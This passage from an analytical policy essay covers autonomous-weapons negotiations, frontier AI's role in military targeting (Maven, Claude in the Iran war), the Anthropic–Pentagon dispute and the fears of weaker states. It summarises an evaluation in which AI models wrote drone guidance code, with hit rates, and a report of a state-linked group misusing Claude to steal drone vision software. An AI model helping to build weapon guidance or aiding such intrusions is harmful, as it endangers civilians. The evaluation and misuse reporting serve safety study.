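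The nuclear ban treaty is the other obvious model. The Assembly voted in December 2016 to open negotiations, and 122 states adopted a treaty the following July. No state with nuclear weapons took part in the negotiations or has joined. An Assembly conference on autonomous weapons would probably attract more of the states that matter, because France, Germany and Italy, which stayed away from the nuclear talks, already want negotiations of some kind. The conference would also include the states that never joined the CCW. Opponents could attend and argue but could not stop a vote.

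Willing states could also negotiate outside the UN, as they did on landmines and cluster munitions. They would need a government to host the meetings, but not a UN resolution. Norway's cluster-munition process began with the support of 46 states, and by September 2026, 76 states were ready to negotiate on the Geneva draft. However, those 76 offered to negotiate inside the CCW, and some would not follow a breakaway group. France told the preparatory committee that it would work towards any mandate that could win consensus. The major powers could also ignore small meetings of like-minded states more easily than a conference open to all UN members.

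Supporters of rules on these weapons disagree about whether to take the talks out of the CCW. Løvold concluded after the November conference that serious states would "have to pursue" such rules "elsewhere". But South Africa, which wants a negotiating mandate, had warned in September against moving the subject out of the CCW, because separate forums might deepen the divisions between states. Brazil called the CCW the best path to meaningful rules, but added that it could not postpone that aim indefinitely. After the conference, Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, told the Associated Press that technology was "moving faster than diplomacy".

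The new mandate makes an early move less likely. Governments reluctant to break with the United States can now say that the group deserves its two years, and Rauf expects any process outside the CCW to depend on what the group achieves by 2028. If supporters wait that long, their best use of the time is probably to finish a complete treaty text in Geneva, including the prohibitions that Russia had removed from the mandate. If the text were then vetoed, they could take it to a vote in the Assembly, as the arms-trade negotiators did in 2013, and the Assembly could adopt it within days. If they have only another set of elements by 2028, they will have to start negotiations almost from the beginning.

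## Whether frontier AI can be separated from military AI

The frontier summits are kept apart from the weapons talks on the assumption that civilian AI models and weapons are separate technologies. That is mostly true of the software inside weapons, which is usually small and specialised. But an attack takes a lot of work before anyone launches a weapon, and in 2026 the American armed forces used a frontier model for some of that work in a major war.

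### The software inside a weapon

The software on a small drone that hunts vehicles only has to recognise a vehicle in the camera's pictures, estimate where it will be a moment later and adjust the motors. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second, so it would fly more than 80 metres if it had to wait three seconds for an answer from a model in a distant data centre.

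| | Software on board a small drone | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Recognise and follow a few kinds of object | Read documents, interpret images, write code, plan, operate other software |
| Hardware | A small chip running on a battery | Large processors in a data centre |
| Speed | Several corrections a second | Seconds or minutes for an answer |
| Link | None needed during the final approach | Usually needed, so an enemy can jam it |
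| Typical mistake | Takes a tractor for a tank | Draws a plausible but false conclusion from a report |
| Main testers | Weapon maker and army | AI company, government institutes, customer |

These differences are good evidence for the summits' separation of frontier AI from military AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), written for US lawmakers, the Pentagon was not publicly known in April to be using any frontier model within autonomous weapons. A laboratory's tests of whether its models could help with biological weapons also don't show whether a drone's vision software confuses an ambulance with an armoured vehicle.

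The separation is weaker during development, because a frontier model can write the drone's software. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested this in *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026). It based the scenario on Ukrainian drones, which use onboard vision to steer themselves through the last few hundred metres after an operator locks the target. Each model had to write code that would guide a simulated drone to a vehicle 300 to 450 metres away, using a camera, motion sensors and a barometer but no satellite navigation. The model could make up to 12 launches, and after each one it received the flight data and could revise its code.

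Drone code written by Claude Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured car on 80 per cent of simulated launches and a moving one on 47 per cent. The rate fell to 8 per cent against a drab vehicle, and no model's code could consistently hit a vehicle that was camouflaged, dodging or surrounded by decoys. Code from Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, hit the parked car on 15 per cent of launches and succeeded on 1.6 per cent across all settings. A group that wanted a real drone of this kind would still need parts and explosives. But the code can run without the model that wrote it, so inspectors who took the drone apart could find no frontier AI in it.

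### How a general-purpose model enters an attack

The best-documented example is the Maven Smart System, software that the American company Palantir built for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes how it combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. An army could use it, for example, to look for a rocket launcher hidden near a village.

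The work begins with sorting intelligence. Specialised vision software scans the video and draws a yellow box around anything that resembles a launcher. A general-purpose model can then read reports about the village, answer an analyst's questions in ordinary language and look for patterns in thousands of earlier detections. People decide what to search for, and analysts are supposed to check the labels. Anthropic's tests suggest that such a model could save a lot of time. Claude Mythos Preview took about 11 minutes to assess some 37,000 words of invented social media posts, which would take a person two and a half hours just to read.

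Next, the software proposes targets and ranks them. An analyst has to confirm that the object is a launcher, not a farm vehicle, and check it against a list of places the army must not hit, such as schools. Maven then compares the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, and a language model can suggest courses of action. A lawyer advises on the likely consequences, and a commander decides whether the expected harm to the village is acceptable and gives the order.

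A model could also direct the drones. An officer might tell it to find and destroy every launcher in a valley, and the model would divide the valley among twenty drones, examine their footage and choose what each should attack. The model and drones together would be an elaborate form of remote control if the officer approved each target, but an autonomous weapon if the officer approved only the mission, even though nobody had changed the software on board the drones.

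| Step | What a general-purpose model can do | What a person decides | Public evidence of an army using a frontier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting intelligence | Summarise reports, find patterns | What to look for, whether the labels are right | Yes |
| Proposing targets | Compare and rank candidates | Whether the object is a lawful target | Reports conflict |
| Planning the strike | Suggest courses of action | Weapon, timing, acceptable harm, the order itself | Yes, in press reports |
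| Directing drones | Assign search areas and targets | Each target, or only the mission | None known |
| Final approach | Write the guidance code beforehand | The target, unless the weapon is autonomous | None known on board |

The frontier model's contribution to Maven's speed is hard to determine. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American unit of about 20 people using Maven matched an Iraq war targeting cell of more than 2,000. Palantir and Anthropic announced only in November 2024 that they would bring Claude to classified networks, so most of that gain probably came from older software. An anonymous official quoted by CSIS estimated that computer vision had made targeting ten times faster and that language models had made it another five times faster.

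### Military uses of frontier models in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic has said that the Pentagon uses its models for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that American forces used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

The largest known use came in the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). By September more than 100,000 people were using Maven, a Pentagon official said in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026).

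Accounts of Claude's role in the Iran war differ. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* relays a Washington Post report that the system suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) argues that Claude does not recommend targets itself, but helps the other parts of Maven work together and makes them easier to operate. Both may be right, because the Post described the whole Maven system and Defense One described one component. Even on the narrower account, Claude helped people use the software that proposed targets.

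The American commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that people would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when, and that AI could do in seconds work that had taken hours or days (RTÉ). On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 170 people, mostly pupils (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). The building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base but was fenced off between 2013 and 2016. American military intelligence apparently missed the change and listed the school as a target.

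Defense One concludes that Maven let the targeting process move faster than people could check it. That is plausible, though out-of-date maps also caused disastrous strikes before AI, and there is no public evidence that Claude chose the school. CSIS thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but it relied partly on Palantir documents. The strike shows at least that a person's approval protects civilians very little if that person relies on the same wrong record as the software.

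Israel has used commercial models too. The Associated Press reported in February 2025 that its army used Microsoft and OpenAI services to transcribe and translate intercepted communications, which officers could then compare with the army's own targeting systems. A civilian company might buy the same transcription and translation services, so the model seems hard to classify as civilian or military without knowing who is using it.

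Other governments' operatives have used frontier models without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently linked to the Russian state, that used Claude to break into Ukrainian and European organisations. The group copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone components, stole the development kit for a drone's vision system and spent several days studying how it worked. The group thus used a frontier model to obtain the small, specialised software that the summits' definitions exclude. CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* reports that an Iran-linked actor also used Claude to try to target American naval forces.

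### Lavender and other targeting software

Lavender, Israeli software that identified suspected fighters in Gaza, was an earlier case of AI proposing targets, but was not a frontier model. The Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew site Local Call described it in April 2024, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers. By the officers' account, the software was trained on data about known members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad and gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the groups' armed wings. At one stage it had marked as many as 37,000 people. The officers said that checks had found it wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

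The Israeli army denied using AI to identify suspected fighters and described the software as a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is accurate, a person approved each attack but often took only about 20 seconds to do so. Megivern writes that Israel's use of AI blurred "the line between human and machine decision-makers".

The Pentagon's early work on Project Maven, which began with specialised image recognition, raises similar doubts. In *Maven's dawn*, written for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined strikes in Somalia from the project's early years and found that civilian harm increased, with no evidence that the AI had reduced it. This doesn't prove that the software caused the increase, since commanders may have changed their tactics at the same time. But Lavender and Somalia both suggest that a summit could have examined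 every frontier model of the day and still missed some of the most serious questions about AI in targeting.

### What Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon (now also called the Department of War). In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions on Claude and permit "all lawful uses." Anthropic agreed to drop all except those on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

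Both limits were narrower than they may sound. Anthropic's terms already allowed the Pentagon to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. The surveillance limit protected only Americans, so it would not have stopped the Pentagon from using Claude to monitor people in Brazil or Nigeria. The company also did not object to Claude's use in strikes that a person approves.

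Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", but that frontier models were not yet reliable enough to power them. Because his objection was about reliability, he might not object to a perfectly reliable weapon, but a treaty supporter who thinks no machine should decide to kill would still oppose it.

The Pentagon's best argument was about who should decide how the military uses AI. Its under secretary for research, Emil Michael, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. An officer facing an incoming attack could hardly do that. Joel Thayer of AFPI, a think tank aligned with President Trump, argues that a supplier should not hold "a private veto over lawful operations", because voters can hold a government to account but not a company. The district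 court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its two limits. Still, Thayer's argument has some force even for people who like those limits, because another company could use the same power to impose worse ones.

Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing the limits. It could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude, or change or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. Even if the Pentagon had accepted the limits, Anthropic would have had to trust it to observe them.

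### The designation and the two court rulings

On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate the company a supply-chain risk or use an emergency production law to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat Claude either as a danger to national security or as essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon six months to phase them out, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. The war in Iran, in which American forces used Claude, began on 28 February.

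On 3 March, Hegseth formalized the designation under a law Congress had written for cases in which an adversary might sabotage military systems. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei a revised draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here".

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand and had exceeded its powers under the first law. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could secretly alter installed models. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin added that the Pentagon was free to buy its AI from another supplier.

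The federal appeals court in Washington considered a similar designation under the second law, passed in 2018. In April it wrote that Anthropic's refusal was the "impetus" for the designation, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On 25 September it nevertheless upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, 2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the secretary was responsible for weighing the risks of new technology. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

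Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Katsas had said "the model is still unpredictable" at the hearing in May. Anthropic thought Claude was too unpredictable to control a weapon, while two judges thought its unpredictability helped to justify removing it from the Pentagon's systems.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse (2026) considers a rehearing likely because the court has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is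 Anthropic's Case Next?*). The September ruling stands until the court acts. Neither court was asked to decide whether a frontier model may lawfully control an autonomous weapon.

### The policies of OpenAI and Google

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The Pentagon's AI strategy requires the "any lawful use" term in every contract for AI services. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX have since agreed to provide their technology on classified networks.

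OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" from its usage policies in January 2024. The version it published in October 2025 forbids customers to develop, buy or use weapons with its services, and requires OpenAI's approval for national-security work. OpenAI announced a separate contract with the Pentagon within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. By OpenAI's account, the contract allows all lawful purposes but bars the Pentagon from using the models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. It also bars intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

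The condition about human control weakens the limit on weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service explains that an officer can exercise this judgment before launch, so the clause may forbid little. OpenAI also kept its own technical safeguards, which Anthropic did not have on the Pentagon's systems. Amodei dismissed them in a leaked memo as "safety theater", though he was writing about a competitor that had just replaced his company.

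Google has moved furthest from its earlier position. It left Project Maven in 2018 after its employees protested, and promised that year not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated accepted norms. It removed that promise in February 2025. Its principles now call for appropriate human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, but they don't specifically ban weapons. Of the three companies, Anthropic had the firmest limit on autonomous weapons, OpenAI has a conditional one, and Google's public principles have none. Company policies are a poor substitute for rules that bind governments, because a government that dislikes one supplier's terms can switch to another.

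### What frontier safety work could add to weapons rules

Laboratories and government institutes have experience testing systems whose behaviour nobody fully understands. They vary the conditions, try to make the system fail and repeat the test with each new version. Armies could use the same methods to judge how reliable a weapon's software is, but they would need to measure different things. Anthropic's drone test counted hits, and a drone that can hit a parked car can probably also hit a parked ambulance. Legal reviewers would need to count how often the software attacks an ambulance, a school bus or a soldier with raised hands, and how often it correctly does not attack.

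Testers could also assess the officers who use targeting software. They might give them a hundred proposed targets, ten of them wrong, with 20 seconds for each, and count how many errors they catch. If the officers miss most of the errors, the army's promise that a person approves every strike means little, and the result would show how much more time or information officers need.

Armies could also copy the practice of reporting incidents. Anthropic published the Russian case and passed information to the authorities and other companies. A similar system for military AI would let one army learn from another's mistaken strike and give negotiators in Geneva evidence they now lack. Governments would resist publishing details that could help an enemy, but an army could report the cause of an error, such as an old map, without revealing how its sensors work. The Pentagon must already report to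 Congress each year, until the end of 2029, on its approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, so some reporting is evidently possible.

Bruun and colleagues report that many governments asked for some of these measures in their submissions to the UN Secretary-General on military AI, including guardrails, traceability and safeguards against bias. Many also wanted rules based on how armies use AI, regardless of the technology. That approach seems better, because a rule about software that proposes targets would cover both Lavender and Maven, while a rule about frontier models would miss Lavender.

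Safety testing cannot establish that an attack is lawful. A model might correctly identify every bridge an enemy uses and rank them by military value, and a commander might then destroy them all at rush hour. The model would have made no mistake, but the attacks could still be unlawful because the harm to civilians was excessive. A laboratory would not know about the commander's order, and improving the model would speed up the search for bridges without making the attacks lawful.

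Former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems in Iran largely worked as programmed, but that the people using them may have been unable to keep up. Thirteen thousand targets in a month is about 430 a day. Engineers can measure how often Maven labels a building correctly, but governments and commanders decide how many targets to strike each day, how many people check them and how much time those people have.

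## Whether autonomous weapons are what weaker states fear most

Critics who say the frontier summits ignored what weaker states fear most are partly making a factual claim. Many of these states have told the UN that autonomous weapons worry them. It is harder to show that they fear these weapons more than cyber attacks or missing out on AI altogether, because hardly anyone has asked them to compare.

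### The dangers states named in 2024

The fullest record is the set of replies to the Secretary-General's 2024 request for views on autonomous weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *Overview of submissions to the United Nations Secretary-General* (2024) counts 91 replies, 58 of them from states, groups of states or international organisations, including CARICOM and ECOWAS. The campaign counts 47 of those 58 as backing some form of prohibition or regulation, a figure the Arms Control Association cites.

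The replies that the UN General Assembly published with the Secretary-General's report show a wide range of concerns.

| State | Dangers it stressed |
|---|---|
| Costa Rica | Drug gangs and other criminals; hacking; arms races |
| Mexico | One-sided wars, easier resort to force, unintended escalation |
| Cuba | Unlawful attacks for which nobody answers |
| Honduras | Hacking, malfunctions, tampering by armed groups |
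| Sierra Leone | Traffickers, terrorists and a regional arms race |
| Malawi | Weapons that target people, or that leave nobody accountable |
| Egypt | A few states' pursuit of dominance; machines deciding to kill |
| Fiji | Criminals, biased software, environmental damage |
| Kiribati | Nuclear launch decisions; harm to civilians and the environment |

Costa Rica, which has no army, thought gangs might use autonomous weapons to guard drug shipments, hold territory and attack police and emergency crews. Nuclear powers carried out 33 tests on two of Kiribati's islands between 1957 and 1962, and with that history in mind Kiribati demanded that they never let autonomous systems control their nuclear weapons. Fiji's concerns included the carbon emissions from training AI models.

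Only some of these governments wrote mainly about a stronger country's army. Costa Rica, Fiji and Sierra Leone were at least as worried about criminals and armed groups. This complicates the complaint against the summits, because the British organisers had made misuse by non-state actors one of their two main subjects. They could have discussed a drug gang's autonomous drone at Bletchley without raising any government's military programme, so their failure to do so is harder to excuse than their silence about armies.

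The replies are weaker evidence about what these states fear *most*. The UN had asked about autonomous weapons, and states did not have to say whether they considered them a greater danger than an AI-designed virus or mass unemployment. The summary records a concern that the risks might fall disproportionately on the global South, but this concerns how the risks are distributed among countries, not how they compare with other dangers.

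African governments are also thinly represented. Only Egypt, Malawi and Sierra Leone submitted their own replies in time for the report. Others spoke through joint texts, such as the ECOWAS communiqué that Sierra Leone attached to its reply. Joint texts show what governments were willing to sign but give little indication of how much each one cared.

### The replies on other military AI

A year later, the UN asked states about military AI and told them to concentrate on uses other than autonomous weapons. This was a better test, because a government that raised the weapons anyway was probably not doing so just because of the question. The United Nations' *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2025) contains the replies.

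Egypt made the strongest statement, calling autonomous weapons "the most pressing threat to the maintenance of international peace and security" among military uses of AI. Mexico also returned to the subject at length, called the weapons a matter of particular concern and objected to separating them from the wider discussion. Egypt came closer than any other Southern government to ranking the threats, but it compared autonomous weapons only with other military uses of AI. Egypt also has one of Africa's largest armies, so it is hardly typical of the countries the critics have in mind.

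Other governments had different worries. Indonesia was "particularly concerned" about AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, which it called an existential risk. El Salvador wanted more attention to software that helps armies decide whom to attack, and wrote that Latin America and the Caribbean lacked the technology and training of richer regions. Peru asked for human control over every decision to use force. Unlike most Latin American supporters of a treaty, it had also signed the 2025 Paris declaration on AI-enabled weapons.

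The African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, an African Union body, pointed out that military AI depends on minerals such as cobalt and lithium, which Africa has in abundance, and that fights over mines already feed wars there. Its examples of current dangers, neither of which requires an autonomous weapon, were the jamming of satellite navigation in eastern Congo, which had affected flights, and armed drones flown by Islamic State's West African branch.

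Egypt was the only African state to reply by the deadline, and no Caribbean or small Pacific island state did. Costa Rica, Fiji, Kiribati, Malawi and Sierra Leone had all written about autonomous weapons the year before. They may have cared more about those weapons than about other military AI, but they also had less time to answer. They had nearly four months in 2024 and only two in 2025, which matters to a foreign ministry with one or two people working on disarmament. In 2024 several could also draw on texts from recent regional conferences about autonomous weapons. Defence ministers of the Americas had agreed recommendations on military AI in October 2024, which Chile cited in its reply, but these did not help the African and Pacific states.

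### Access, jobs and data

In general debates about AI, governments in the same regions talk much more about getting the technology. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, most African governments backed an Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, which proposed a $60 billion fund and dealt largely with computing power, data, skills and investment. In July 2024 the General Assembly adopted without a vote a Chinese-led resolution on helping developing countries build AI capacity. More than 140 countries sponsored it.

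The 2024 resolution does not show that weaker states fear exclusion from AI more than they fear weapons. It covers only the non-military domain, so its sponsors could not have used it to ask for rules on weapons. The disarmament replies have the reverse problem. Different officials also write the texts. A disarmament diplomat in Geneva and a digital minister in Kigali may work for the same government but describe its fears quite differently.

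Comparing the topics governments raise unprompted is somewhat more informative. Governments repeatedly bring up access to technology in replies about weapons. Argentina, a sponsor of the 2022 draft treaty, insisted that new rules must not limit any state's right to acquire or develop autonomous technology. Egypt opposed "discriminatory export controls", and Sierra Leone's communiqué began with AI's potential economic benefits. Autonomous weapons appear less often in texts about development, although the African Commission notes that the African Union's continental AI strategy warns about them. On this rough comparison, access looks like the more constant concern.

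The two concerns may also be connected. A government that expects to import all its AI has reason to worry both about being refused useful software and about facing weapons it cannot build or counter. Argentina connected them when it warned that an arms race in autonomous weapons could widen technological disparities.

### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Besides states' statements about what they fear, there is evidence from what has happened to them, and supporters of a treaty cite Libya most often. In March 2020, forces allied to the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A year later, the UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which monitors the arms embargo on the country, reported that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down Haftar's convoys.

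The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish drone with four rotors and an explosive charge. The panel wrote that these weapons had been programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, and called this a true "fire, forget and find" capability. News reports soon described the incident as the first time an autonomous weapon had killed someone.

The panel had not established that. It described what the weapon could do but left open whether any Kargu-2 in Libya had attacked in that mode. It did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, and the heavy casualties it mentioned came from a campaign that also involved larger, remotely flown drones. The head of STM, the manufacturer, said in 2021 that the drone could not attack unless an operator pressed a button. He had a commercial reason to say so, but the panel published nothing that disproves it.

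Libya is better evidence of how such weapons might reach a weaker state. A foreign government backed one side, and the panel also found that the Kargu-2 arrived despite a binding UN embargo. If a Security Council embargo did not keep the weapon out, a treaty that the supplier had not joined probably would not have either.

### Drone wars in Sudan, Ethiopia and the Sahel

There is far better evidence that people in Africa are dying in drone attacks. Deen cites UN reports that strikes across three Sudanese states killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children, over one weekend in autumn 2026. A Sudanese official said an earlier attack had killed more than 150. Deen presents drones as autonomous weapons but does not indicate that those in Sudan chose their own targets.

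Both the Sudanese army and its opponent, the Rapid Support Forces, use larger drones whose crews watch video and decide when to fire. They also launch one-way drones that fly to coordinates someone entered beforehand. These drones can hit a clinic as easily as a barracks, and there may be no one watching when they arrive. But because a person chose the location, the drones fall outside the usual definition of an autonomous weapon.

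In Ethiopia, government forces used imported drones against rebels in the northern region of Tigray. In January 2022 a strike on a camp for displaced people at Dedebit killed at least 57 civilians, according to Human Rights Watch. Its researchers matched fragments to a guided bomb carried by the Turkish Bayraktar TB2. A crew on the ground flies the TB2 and releases its weapons, so if that identification is right, a person approved the attack.

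The wars of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, follow the same pattern. Human Rights Watch found that three drone strikes by Burkina Faso's army in 2023 killed at least 60 civilians at two markets and a funeral. The drones were again TB2s. The army's jihadist opponents drop explosives from cheap commercial drones, which they steer by hand.

In all these wars, the documented harm comes overwhelmingly from weapons whose targets people choose. Neither better rules on autonomous weapons nor a Bletchley session about them would have protected the families at Dedebit. A fear of armed drones in general matches these countries' recent experience most closely. Cuba came closest to expressing that fear in 2024, when it asked for a treaty that would also regulate semi-autonomous weapons, "including drones".

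Supporters of a treaty can reply that they want to act before the killing starts. Jamming gives every army a reason to make drones that work without a radio link, and a supplier could add target-recognition software to drones already in African hands. The reply is reasonable, but it means that the case for a treaty rests on a forecast, as does most of the case for worrying about frontier AI.

### India's objections

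Southern governments disagree on whether a treaty would help. When the First Committee voted on the first autonomous-weapons resolution in November 2023, India, Mali and Niger joined Russia and Belarus in voting against it.

India said in its 2024 reply that the CCW is the right forum because it balances military need against humanitarian concerns, and that it does not want "parallel sets of rules" created elsewhere. India also expects new technology to improve compliance with humanitarian law in general, and wants states to build on what the expert group agreed in 2023.

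India argues on strategic grounds that states "inhabit differing security realities". It has disputed borders with two nuclear-armed neighbours, China and Pakistan. It has bought the Harpy and its successor, the Harop, from Israel, and Pakistan said it shot down at least 25 Harops during four days of fighting in May 2025. India therefore has a strong interest in any treaty that might require it to modify or give up some of those weapons.

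The other argument is about development. India says emerging technologies can reduce poverty, and warns against stigmatising them or restricting access to them. Other states restricted India's access to nuclear and missile technology for decades after its first nuclear test in 1974, so it has some reason to suspect that rules presented as safety measures will work as export controls. Egypt and Argentina have a similar worry, though both supported bans on some autonomous weapons.

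Pakistan drew the opposite conclusion from its rivalry with India. It wants a binding protocol, and warned the UN in 2024 about faster decisions in tense regions with "a history of accidental launch incidents". In 2022, India had accidentally fired a cruise missile that landed in Pakistan. The weaker of two rivals may support a treaty because it would limit the stronger one's advantage, and the stronger may oppose it for the same reason. That would explain India and Pakistan's disagreement better than any shared Southern outlook.

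India's vote shows that not every country in the global South wants a treaty, but India is a large military power, so its vote is weak evidence of what Malawi or Fiji fears.

### Mali, Niger and the African buyers of armed drones

Mali and Niger are much better examples of weaker states that dissent. Neither explained its vote against the resolution publicly in any detail. Both had military governments that were fighting jihadist insurgents with Turkish drones, and Mali also relied on Russian fighters. They may have voted no out of loyalty to Russia or to keep their choice of weapons open. But Burkina Faso, which had a similar government and the same drones, did not vote against the resolution.

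The opposition soon weakened. In the full Assembly in December 2023, Niger abstained, while India and Mali again voted no. A year later, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the second resolution, and India abstained. That resolution asked only for consultations in New York, so the change does not show that India, Mali or Niger had come to favour a treaty.

The regional texts may not represent these governments' views either. In Freetown, ECOWAS members called for a treaty on West Africa's behalf. Three months earlier, Mali, Niger and Burkina Faso, which had some of the most intense drone wars, had announced that they were leaving the group.

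A state can buy armed drones and still support rules on autonomous ones. Nigeria has bought them while sponsoring the draft treaty. Armed drones appeal to an army that has few aircraft and must cover a country as large as Niger. A TB2 costs a few million dollars, a small fraction of the price of a fighter jet, and can watch a road for most of a day. Turkey and China have also been more willing than the United States to sell armed drones with few conditions.

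In December 2023 a Nigerian army drone bombed a religious gathering in the village of Tudun Biri and killed at least 85 people. The army said it had mistaken the villagers for bandits. Because a person made that judgement, neither Nigeria's draft treaty nor any other treaty on autonomous weapons would have stopped the strike. Governments that fly these drones also give up fairly little by supporting a ban on weapons they don't have.

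### Cyber attacks and epidemics

The contrast between rich and poor countries' fears is less clear when one considers who would suffer from the dangers the summits did discuss. Costa Rica is the clearest example. In April 2022, ten months before it hosted the Belén conference, a criminal group called Conti broke into its government's computers and disabled the tax and customs systems. The president declared a national emergency, and a second group then attacked the public health service. Later that year, a cyberattack on Vanuatu's government left officials working on paper and private email accounts for weeks.

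As far as anyone knows, neither attack needed AI. But AI that makes such attacks cheaper would be particularly dangerous to a country with few security specialists. Costa Rica has already suffered serious damage from cybercrime, but there is no public record of an autonomous weapon attacking anyone there.

The same is true of disease. The Ebola epidemic of 2014 to 2016 killed nearly 4,000 people in Sierra Leone, which had too few doctors and hospital beds. Rich countries bought most of the early supply of Covid-19 vaccines, and by the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Poor countries would probably face the same shortages if someone designed a pathogen with an AI model's help. Sierra Leone therefore has a strong interest in whether an American company tests its models for help with biological weapons, even if no Sierra Leonean official takes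 part in the test.

Some governments have raised concerns about uses of AI other than autonomous weapons. Several states told the United Nations in 2025 that AI might help attackers strike critical infrastructure or help armed groups obtain weapons of mass destruction. Mexico warned about the malicious use of generative models. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 appeal for control of frontier models.

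This is the best reply to the charge that Bletchley served only the rich. Tests that stop a model from helping a terrorist protect people everywhere, including those whose governments were not invited. But the protection is incomplete, because if a company withholds a dangerous model and offers it only to selected defenders, banks in London may repair their software long before a ministry in Port Vila does. Weaker states could share the fear and still be the last to benefit from the summits' remedies.

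### What evidence could settle the question

Conferences are a better sign of priorities than speeches because they take money and officials' time. Within 14 months, Costa Rica, Trinidad and Tobago, the Philippines and Sierra Leone each hosted a regional meeting on autonomous weapons. These meetings are the strongest evidence for the critics, since the governments chose to take up the subject. However, campaigners helped with some of the meetings, and Rwanda put similar effort into the Kigali summit, which was about investment and access.

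Votes reveal less about what states fear most, because a government can vote for resolutions on both weapons and AI training programmes without choosing between them, and it gives up almost nothing by doing so. Public opinion polls have a similar weakness so far. In an Ipsos survey for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, published in early 2021, 61 per cent of respondents in 28 countries opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war, but Ipsos did not ask whether they feared the weapons more than losing their jobs.

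A more useful survey would ask officials to divide 100 points among a list of AI dangers: autonomous weapons, remotely flown drones, cyber attacks, engineered diseases, disinformation, unemployment and exclusion from the technology. Researchers would need answers from the defence, health, finance and digital ministries as well as from diplomats. They would also have to report each country's results separately, because an average of the answers from Mali and Costa Rica would not accurately describe either country's views.

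Without running a survey, researchers could start by counting how often Caribbean, African, Latin American and Pacific leaders have raised each AI danger in their annual September speeches to the General Assembly since 2023. Leaders choose their own subjects and have only about fifteen minutes, so time spent on autonomous weapons is time taken from debt, climate or access to AI. The counts would not measure fear exactly, but they would show which dangers leaders choose to mention.
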